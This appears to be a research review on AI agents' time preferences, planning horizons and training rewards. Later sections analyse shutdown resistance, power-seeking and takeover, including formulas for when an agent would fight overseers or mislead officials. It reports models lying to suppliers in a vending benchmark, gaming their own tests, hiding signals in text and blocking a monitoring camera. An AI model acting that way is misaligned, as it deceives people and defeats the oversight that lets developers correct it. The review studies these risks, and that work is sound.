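A model could still get a perfect score by applying a crude rule. The Claude models chose the early payment for every deadline under ten years and switched almost completely to the later one at ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the models were applying a cut-off rather than checking which payment could arrive by the deadline. The answers fit either explanation, because the correct choice also changes at ten years. Testing deadlines of nine and eleven years wouldn't separate the two explanations, but moving the later payment to seven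 years would.

Without any deadline, the order of the options affected some frontier models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either position. GPT-5.4 was also fairly consistent, and it was more willing to wait when the later payment was larger, as expected of a real trade-off between delay and amount.

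### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict between "less patient than people" and "more patient than people" comes from the people. Goli and Singh cite two Danish studies in which people discounted money by 25% to 28% a year. The survey that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used found much steeper discounting. The difference is easier to see if every result is converted into the sum that would be as good in a year's time as $100 now:

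| Who is choosing | Sum in a year that equals $100 now |
|---|---|
| People, 27-question survey | $575 |
| GPT-4, answering directly (Goli and Singh) | $272–321 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first (Goli and Singh) | $221–247 |
| Qwen3-4B, 27-question survey | $191 |
| Claude and Gemini, 27-question survey | $158 |
| People, Danish studies | $125–128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Fish and colleagues) | $112 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Fish and colleagues) | $105 |

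GPT-4 appears less patient than the Danes but more patient than the people who took the survey. The same is true of the Claude and Gemini models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe as far more patient than humans. The comparison is rough because the survey used small sums and delays of days or months, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. But it shows that "more patient than people" means little unless a researcher specifies which people and how much money they were choosing about.

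The models differ too. Those from 2023 and 2024 often misunderstood the question, and small models still do. The difference between GPT-4's results and Claude 4.5 Opus's probably reflects a real improvement in financial reasoning, though nobody has given both models the same test.

Prompts can also change whose preference a model reports. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models eight choices between small sums at different dates and varied the role each model played. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini became much more patient when told to be future-oriented, and favoured earlier rewards when told to imagine living through a disaster. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while a small Llama model's answers to one question varied widely. GPT-4o's choices sometimes shifted in the opposite direction to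 the one prompted. One model wrote that it had estimated what a typical person would say rather than reporting a preference of its own.

This explanation fits much of the evidence. A model asked to be a survey participant may imitate an impatient person, and a model asked which payment is better may calculate the return. Imitation could also explain why hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better in 2025, because larger models generally mimic people better. If so, a model could reproduce the human pattern without the evolutionary history that produced it, and lose it when a prompt or further training led the model to calculate instead. None of these studies varied the training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

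The two results for Qwen3-4B show that the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of model. Fitting $k$ to answers from a fixed list of questions yields a best value even if no single value fits them well. Searching for the switching point reveals answers that make no sense. Dropping inconsistent models, as Mazeika and colleagues did, makes the remaining ones look more human.

### Whether talk about money predicts action

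Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models would do what they say. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* gives that assumption some support for people, having found that they make similar choices whether or not they will receive the money. But people answering a hypothetical question know what it is like to need money by a certain date, such as when rent is due, while a language model has no expenses and will never receive the $120. Even perfectly consistent answers may only show that it has learned how such questions are usually answered.

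Many uses of AI involve other people's time and money. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) asks a model to advise a user who has been offered one sum now or another later, and tests whether altering the model's internal activity can shift the advice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried a similar intervention on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which at the best setting made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times higher. This suggests that the model represents something about time that affects its answers, but a preference that changes so easily may not be very deep.

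In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), He, Goethals and colleagues asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The minimum acceptable payment, averaged by continent, ranged from about $1 to $6 for GLM-5.2 and from $15 to $19 for Mistral-Large-3. On one of the three wordings, Mistral-Large-3's minimum was $25, the highest amount on offer, for users in all 193 countries. The experiment measured the price of waiting rather than discounting, but an agent that booked appointments would have to make this kind of decision. Its choices could depend more on the wording of the request than on how much the user minded waiting.

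Testing an agent for present bias would require delayed results that matter to its task. Suppose an agent runs a museum's website and is judged by the total number of visitors over the year. In June it can either run a promotion that brings 1,000 visitors immediately or repair the booking page, which will bring 1,200 in July. The tester tells one set of copies that it is January and asks them to plan for June. A second set gets the same facts but is told that it is June and that they must act now. Both sets know that the museum will keep the agent all year, so doubt about whether it will still be there in July can't justify choosing the promotion.

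An agent without present bias should choose the repair in both cases, though it might choose the promotion in both if it is impatient but consistent. If the January copies mostly plan the repair and the June copies mostly run the promotion, the agent has present bias, however it answers questions about $100 now or $120 later. None of the studies above included a test like this, so the evidence on whether language models have present bias still comes almost entirely from their answers to questions about hypothetical money.

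## Short horizons produced by training and use

An agent could pass the museum test, and so show no present bias, yet still run the website in a way that leaves the museum with fewer visitors next year. Its training may never have rewarded results that far ahead, or the museum may have told it that only this year counts.

Suppose a coding agent adds features to a hospital's booking program. The program repeats the rule for cancelling appointments on dozens of screens, so each new feature takes an hour longer than it should. Moving the rule to one place would take 20 hours but save an hour on every later feature, so the hospital would save a net 80 hours over the next 100 features. Whether the agent makes this change depends on which of those hours affect its reward.

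### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the reward counts every hour saved, but the developers train the agent with a discount factor, $\gamma$, below 1. A reward of 1 at every step, starting now and continuing forever, is then worth

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This number, called the effective horizon, is 10 steps if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 steps if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but not much. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward 10 steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and one 50 steps away keeps about 0.5%.

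Suppose tidying a program takes an agent 20 hours and saves it one hour on each later feature. If each feature is one step and the agent's discount factor is $\gamma$, the savings start at the next step and are worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ hours. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 99 hours, so the agent should tidy the program. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is only 9 hours, so the agent should not. Because the agent discounts exponentially, it would never reverse its own plans.

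The effective horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how long each step takes. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, an agent that completes one feature a day looks about 100 days ahead, while an agent that issues one command a minute looks less than two hours ahead.

An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can be just as short-sighted if its episodes end too soon. If the developers stop scoring after ten more features, tidying the program can save only ten hours before the score is final.

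A recent test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had a similar problem. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, had three models start five real businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received $1,000 and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by average profit, with no sales and an average loss of $89. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales but lost about $203 each. A business that spends money to find customers will usually look worse after 77 hours than one that does almost nothing. Training an agent on its 77-hour profit could therefore teach it to do almost nothing, even if advertising would have made more money over a year.

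Longer episodes don't help if the reward measures something that happens before the real result. The coding agent's reward might depend only on whether each feature passes its tests. The untidy program can pass them as well as the tidy one, so the agent would have the same score after 100 features either way. The hospital's programmers would have to do the extra maintenance, which the reward wouldn't measure. User ratings can have the same fault. A patient may give a chatbot five stars for clear advice and discover weeks later that it was wrong. Flattery can also earn a good rating before anyone knows how the advice worked out.

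Finally, the short horizon may come from the agent's owner. If the hospital tells the agent to finish as many features as possible this quarter, an agent that follows instructions will ignore next year's maintenance, no matter how much it values the future. An agent that runs the hospital's app might similarly raise this month's visits by sending alarming reminders, even though these will eventually lead patients to delete the app.

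The table compares these cases for the coding agent:

| What the agent's reward or instructions count | Hours saved that count | Is it worth 20 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| All later savings, with $\gamma$ = 0.99 | 99 | Yes |
| All later savings, with $\gamma$ = 0.9 | 9 | No |
| Savings on the next ten features, without discounting | 10 | No |
| Savings this quarter, with 15 features to come | 15 | No |
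| Passing the tests for each feature | 0 | No |

An observer who saw only the untidy program could not tell these causes apart, but they need different remedies. The hospital can change a quarterly target with one sentence, whereas a habit that training has strengthened may continue after the target changes.

A narrow target doesn't fully determine how an agent behaves. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is told that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had been paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. That was too early in the year for the approaching end to explain the lie. Lying also wasn't necessary for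 a high score, because GPT-6 Astra had the same target, never lied, and made more money than any of the three.

### Greedy choices

Agents can also be short-sighted in how they gather information. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The model chose from a row of buttons, and each button gave random rewards around its own average. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could, and it could see the rewards from its earlier presses.

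To see why exploring matters, imagine a simpler game in which each of five buttons gives a fixed reward. After five presses, the best reward the agent has found is 0.5, and it has not yet tried the yellow button, which gives either 1 or 0. Trying yellow could lose 0.5 once or gain 0.5 on each of the 45 remaining presses, so it is worth trying if the chance that it gives 1 is more than about 2%. With only one press left, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

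The Gemma models stopped exploring far too early. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. They tried few new buttons after the first ten presses. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. When they answered without reasoning first, all three sizes tried only about a quarter of ten buttons.

The smallest model also had a cruder fault. When one button appeared many times in its record, it chose that button 96% of the time, even if the button gave low rewards. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this copying comes from pre-training.

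The largest model usually failed to press the right button even after working out which one it was. The researchers told it to write out a standard rule for exploring, do the calculations, and act on them. The rule adds a bonus to each button's average payment, and the bonus is larger for buttons the player has pressed less. The model identified the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

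The model had worked out which button to press and then pressed a familiar one instead. This differs from present bias, because nobody offered the model a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A person who works out the best route and then drives the usual way makes a similar mistake without being impatient.

Training reduced the problem. Schmied and colleagues had the smaller models play many such games and strengthened the reasoning that led to higher rewards. Their method credited each press with the rewards that came after it, so a press could earn credit for revealing a better button. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. When the record showed a button up to ten times, the model's tendency to repeat the most frequent one fell from 70% to 35%.

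Giving the model an extra point during training for each untried button it pressed worked better, raising the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. Training on examples from an expert program let the smallest model perform about as well as the expert. Requiring the largest model to try every button at the start also helped, bringing it close to the best possible play. That model could use information well but didn't gather enough on its own.

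The results are good evidence that a language model can act greedily even when it has identified a better option, and that the training reward affects how often it does so. They don't reliably show how often today's leading agents do this, because the models tested were small ones from 2024 and 50 presses are too few to explore 20 buttons properly.

### How far ahead agents can work

An agent may also neglect the future because it can't manage a long task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by the time a task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate the human time for each task and fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In its usual form, the curve is

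$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $b$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The agent may finish in much less time than a human, and $h$ doesn't measure how much weight the agent gives to later results.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours. Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

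METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

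The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were faster or slower than average by about as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

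Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

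Agents do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

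Training may explain part of this gap. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and coding, and harder when success takes months to confirm. Training on early rewards may therefore limit what agents can do as well as what they pay attention to.

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep working sensibly over thousands of decisions. The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models forgot orders, misread delivery dates, or fell into long, irrelevant "meltdown" loops. These failures were not clearly connected to when a model's working memory filled up.

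Newer models do much better. In Andon Labs' second version, each starts with $500, and a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The table gives average results from September to November 2026, rounded to the nearest $100:

| Model | Developer | Balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,500 |
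| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating or changing suppliers. But a model that is strong elsewhere may do worse here. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods.

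Fable 5.2's small orders may reflect caution rather than a failure to think ahead, since it also recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it, and suspected that suppliers and complaining customers were traps. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its low score. Caution, poor bargaining and weak record-keeping can all reduce a year's profit even if an agent has no preference for early rewards.

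### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A short horizon can also be a safety measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that aims to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn reward in ways developers would not want. Ordinary training can reinforce such plans even when no person would recognise them as harmful.

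At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises the present reward plus the discounted rewards of later steps:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\operatorname{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$ and $T$ is the last step. MONA removes the sum and adds an overseer's judgement:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Removing the sum is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0, which gives an effective horizon of one step. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

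In the main experiment, which resembles the hospital example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The second depended mainly on how many of the tests the code passed.

Suppose an agent earns 0.9 at the first step whether it writes easy or thorough tests, and its code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two steps together, so it favors easy tests, with a total of 1.9, over thorough ones, with 1.5. MONA compares only the first-step scores, which are equal, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier. If an overseer gave thorough tests another 0.1 for their future usefulness, the agent would have a reason to prefer them.

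The results largely matched this prediction. Over ten repetitions, models trained the ordinary way wrote simple tests and code that scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA models earned less reward in training, but their code did better on the separate tests. The two methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether training passed the second reward back to the first step.

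In the booking program example, a longer horizon would help if the reward counted maintenance, but in this result the reward was faulty and a longer horizon gave the model more ways to exploit it. The hospital could score each feature separately and add a senior programmer's estimate of how easy the code will be to change. That would give the agent a reason to tidy up without waiting years for the maintenance bills, but only if the estimate was good.

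The overseer must base approval on a prediction, because approval that depends on actual outcomes can bring the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Models trained with MONA did not do this and scored about as well as they could without using nationality. But the hidden signals returned when approval came from having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result.

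Developers do not need to shorten the horizon all the way to one step. In a simple grid game, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while agents with a one-step horizon did not. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some intermediate horizons still let them finish without cheating.

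MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The coding model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. An agent could also mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA removes only the training incentive for long-term schemes, so a model might still pursue one it had picked up elsewhere, for instance from a character in its training text.

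An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than one with ordinary training. Some of the missed reward would have come from cheating, but some may have come from good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of 2025. They designed MONA for future agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

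## Whether longer horizons make agents safer

MONA makes an agent short-sighted to keep it safe, though people usually consider short-sightedness a failing. An AI agent without it would be better in some ways, but the patience that makes an agent a good long-term partner also gives it more reason to resist shutdown. Simple arithmetic shows how closely these two effects are linked.

### What patience is good for

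Suppose an agent buys coffee beans for a chain of cafés. It gains 1 each month that it honours its contract with a farmers' cooperative. It could gain 5 by cheating the farmers once, but they would never sell to it again. If $\gamma$ is its monthly discount factor, honouring the contract for ever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent stays honest if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. This depends on the farmers finding out, because even a patient agent loses nothing from a fraud that nobody discovers.

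A patient agent also gives more weight to distant harms. Suppose an agent designing a landfill could save $1 million now by using a thin lining that will leak in 30 years and do $10 million of damage. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9 a year, that damage counts for only about $0.4 million today, so the agent chooses the thin lining. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, it counts for $7.4 million, so the agent pays for a thicker lining if it cares about the damage at all.

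Investment needs patience too. Suppose an agent earns 1 a step. It can instead earn nothing for $n$ steps and then $R$ a step for ever. The investment is better if

$$\frac{\gamma^n R}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \gamma > R^{-1/n}$$

To give up ten steps' earnings in order to double its income afterwards, the agent needs a $\gamma$ above 0.933.

### What a patient agent would pay to stay on

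Now suppose that someone is about to switch the same agent off. It can prevent this at a one-off cost $c$, and will then earn 1 a step from the next step on. If it shuts down, it earns nothing. It resists if

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > c, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \gamma > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

An agent only just patient enough for the ten-step investment would therefore give up almost 14 steps' earnings to stay on. The table shows the same calculation for other investments that double the agent's income:

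| Steps without income | $\gamma$ needed to invest | Most that such an agent would pay to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 step's earnings |
| 10 | 0.933 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 71.6 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 143.8 |

If developers give an agent enough patience for the investment, it will also be willing to accept the cost $c$ of disobeying, unless they change something else. For instance, they could raise $c$ by making the agent averse to disobeying.

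Thornley (2024) proved a more general version in *The Shutdown Problem*. Under conditions that seem innocuous, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, or in some cases to get the button pressed. In his example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. Making agents impatient could help, but an agent that wouldn't give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow would not be much use for research.

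Present bias complicates this slightly. An agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.95 would give up as much as 19 steps' reward to stay on. If it also multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by 0.8, as in Laibson's formula, it will give up only 15.2 steps' reward when the loss is immediate. Suppose resisting means giving up 17. The agent plans to resist while the loss and the benefit both lie in the future, but it backs out once the loss is immediate. An agent without present bias would carry out the plan. This human weakness can prevent resistance, but only when the loss falls in the narrow range between 15.2 and 19 steps' reward.

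### What the theorems require

The 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues is really a set of results, which require different discount factors:

| Result | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| A state that offers at least the same options as another usually gives at least as much power | Any $\gamma$ |
| The best policy tends to lead towards the larger of two sets of options | Any $\gamma$ |
| The best policy tends to avoid shutdown in many common environments | $\gamma = 1$ |
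| A move that gains strictly more power at $\gamma = 1$ still does so | $\gamma$ close enough to 1 |
| Agents tend to gather resources at others' expense | $\gamma$ close to 1, a conjecture |

The results for any $\gamma$ apply to few environments, because the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one that matches it step by step. When $\gamma$ is 1, only the long-run average reward counts, so only the states where the agent can end up matter, regardless of how it gets there. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can go left and die, or go another way and reach thousands of states in which it could remain. Most reward functions favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

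Turner and colleagues were describing this case when they stated that agents would generally stop people from deactivating them. Thorstad also notes that their explanation of shutdown avoidance relies on a result that assumes no discounting. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the results to discount factors just below 1 for almost all reward functions.

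Even a result that holds at any $\gamma$ can imply little about an impatient agent. An agent with a $\gamma$ of 0 compares only the rewards of the states it could enter next. If we draw those rewards independently from the same distribution, shutdown is as likely to have the highest reward as any other single state. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the larger set of options does *at least* as well.

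Another example from Turner and colleagues separates the direction of a preference from its strength. Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. Once shut down, an agent collects the reward of a single state for ever. An agent that is still running can choose the better of two states and remain there. By their measure, shutdown gives a power of 1/2 and the choice gives a power of 2/3, whatever the value of $\gamma$. But the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from having the choice is larger by

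$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The gain from having the choice is about 0.17 for an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 16.5 at 0.99. Only the most patient of the three agents would give up a lot to keep it.

### Agents that have been through training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether these results still hold after training. Training rules out many goals but usually leaves several. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ran to the end instead of to the coin.

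Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent acquires, at random, one of the goals that fit its training. The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and has to choose between shutting down and carrying on. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting produces a new goal that fits the training equally well, because neither shutdown nor that state occurred in training. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward once but the other reward repeatedly, so a patient enough agent with the new goal prefers to carry on. If $n$ states allow such a swap, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the fitting goals favour avoiding shutdown.

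A higher $\gamma$ raises $n$ because states that take longer to reach begin to count. A state in which the agent can remain counts at any $\gamma$ above 0 if it is one step away, but only above about 0.82 if it is ten steps away and about 0.97 if it is a hundred steps away. Suppose one such state is one step away, four are ten steps away and 14 are a hundred steps away. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is then at least 50% at a $\gamma$ of 0.5, 83% at 0.9 and 95% at 0.99.

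The theorem's weak point is its random choice of goal, which Krakovna and Kramar themselves list among the assumptions that need more work. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) imagines an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake. If training left the agent's goals in new situations open, it would be no more likely to leave the snake than to steal it. Thorstad points out that current models apply what they have learned to new cases much better than this. He seems right, though the CoinRun agent shows that training doesn't always carry over to new cases. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how patience would affect an agent with an unintended goal than about how often training produces such an agent.

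### When confrontation pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how patient an agent would have to be to fight its overseers. The agent earns 1 a step, and at each step people shut it down with probability $p$. At a cost $C$, it can give up the current step's earnings and take control for good. Its expected totals are

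$$V_{\text{cooperate}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{confront}}=-C+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

If confrontation costs nothing beyond the lost step, the agent is indifferent at

$$\gamma^*=\frac{1-\sqrt p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt p}$$

For a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, this critical value is 0.91. A more patient agent would fight even at some cost:

| Discount factor | Highest cost worth paying, 1% risk of shutdown | Highest cost worth paying, 10% risk |
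|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Would not fight even at no cost | Would not fight even at no cost |
| 0.9 | Would not fight even at no cost | 3.7 steps' earnings |
| 0.99 | 48.7 | 89.8 |
| 0.999 | 908 | 989 |

An agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 would accept a 1% risk of being shut down but fight to escape a 10% risk. Nervous overseers who start shutting agents down more often could therefore give a moderately patient agent a reason to fight that it didn't have before.

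The model makes confrontation look too attractive because it assumes that takeover always succeeds. Suppose a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. At a 1% risk and with no other penalty, an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would need a 51% chance of success to choose confrontation, while one with a $\gamma$ of 0.999 would need only about 9%. The more patient agent accepts much worse odds because it gives more weight to the rewards it would receive after a successful takeover.

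Saklakov also proves that an aligned agent never confronts people, at any discount factor. This follows almost directly from the definition of an aligned agent, which makes the penalty for confrontation larger than any possible gain. Still, the proof shows that patience alone doesn't make an agent confront people.

### Why developers may build patient agents anyway

If patience makes agents more dangerous, developers could give them short-term objectives instead. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks this might well help. An agent with a long-term objective has time to gain power and use it, and can justify temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until people deploy it. An agent with a short-term objective has less reason to seek power or make such sacrifices, and is more likely to give up power after using it. It could still do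 great harm in a short time if it were capable enough.

But Carlsmith doubts that developers will keep to short-term objectives. People want to run factories and companies, manage scientific experiments and win political campaigns, all of which take a long time. Competition will push them to automate more of this work. He also expects training on tasks with many steps to produce far-sighted agents by default, although he thinks developers may find short-sightedness easier to instil and check than more detailed features of a goal.

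The length of tasks that agents can finish has grown rapidly, which fits the first part of this argument but is little evidence that agents value later results more. Carlsmith also concedes that short-sighted systems can carry out parts of a long project and write long-term plans for people to approve. A construction firm could have one agent draft a ten-year plan and others complete a day's work at a time, with managers deciding what happens next. This would slow the firm somewhat, and a competitor that left those decisions to an agent might win its contracts.

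Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this once the agents are capable enough. They propose laws that would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, tightly control the resources needed to make them, and require reporting.

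Where regulators can enforce it, the ban answers Carlsmith's worry about competition, since a firm's rivals are bound by it too. Deciding which agents it should cover is harder. An agent that can finish a week of programming may have no goal beyond that work, while one with a distant aim may look like an ordinary assistant. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which are easier to observe than goals. But an agent may take many actions toward a modest goal, or might need only a few well-chosen emails to pursue a distant one.

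*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a short planning horizon as one of several ways to make agents less dangerous. The others include restricting an agent's knowledge to one field, limiting what it can do, and having a separate system check its actions. These other measures would help even if developers had misjudged how far ahead an agent could plan.

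### Patient agents that care about people

All of these calculations leave out the agent's other goals. Thorstad objects that concern for people's welfare or preferences could outweigh the agent's reasons to stay on. An urgent shutdown request should also lead the agent to conclude that continuing is more likely to end badly. If the agent cares about people, patience strengthens this reason to shut down, because a patient agent gives more weight to the decades that a catastrophe would ruin.

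Clark (2026) replies in *The Veto Variable* that concern for welfare would stop an agent from destroying people but not from managing their power to overrule it. For example, an agent might run a city's water supply and care only about the total welfare of its million residents, ten of whom are officials who can switch it off. If the agent is sure that switching it off would make the water worse, it can mislead the officials with little loss to the total and expect everyone else to benefit. A more patient agent would count that benefit over more years.

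Clark's argument assumes that the agent adds up welfare across people and that manipulation harms only the officials. The agent must also be certain of its goal and see no value in being corrected, and Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how many systems are like this. An agent that thought the officials might catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them well informed, and a more patient agent would have a stronger one. An agent that respected people's preferences would also have a reason not to deceive the officials, even if deception reduced nobody's welfare. So Thorstad's objection is strongest for an agent that cares about people's decisions as well as their welfare, or that doubts its own judgement.

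### Long tasks that end

A task can also be long without giving the agent an open-ended goal. Suppose an agent in Saklakov's model doesn't discount the future, but cares only about a task that ends after 20 steps. With a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, it expects to earn 18.2 by cooperating and 19 by taking control, so it would give up at most 0.8 steps' earnings to fight. For a task of 100 steps, it would give up as much as 35.6 steps' earnings. If the goal had no end, it would give up any amount. An undiscounted goal that ends soon can therefore be safer than a discounted one that never ends.

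The difficulty is making sure that the agent's goal ends with the task. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that long training episodes don't by themselves give a model goals that reach beyond the episode. But he adds that a model without such goals may still hide its intentions if people would otherwise shut it down before the episode ends. In a year-long episode, this behavior could look much like the scheming of an agent with a permanent goal.

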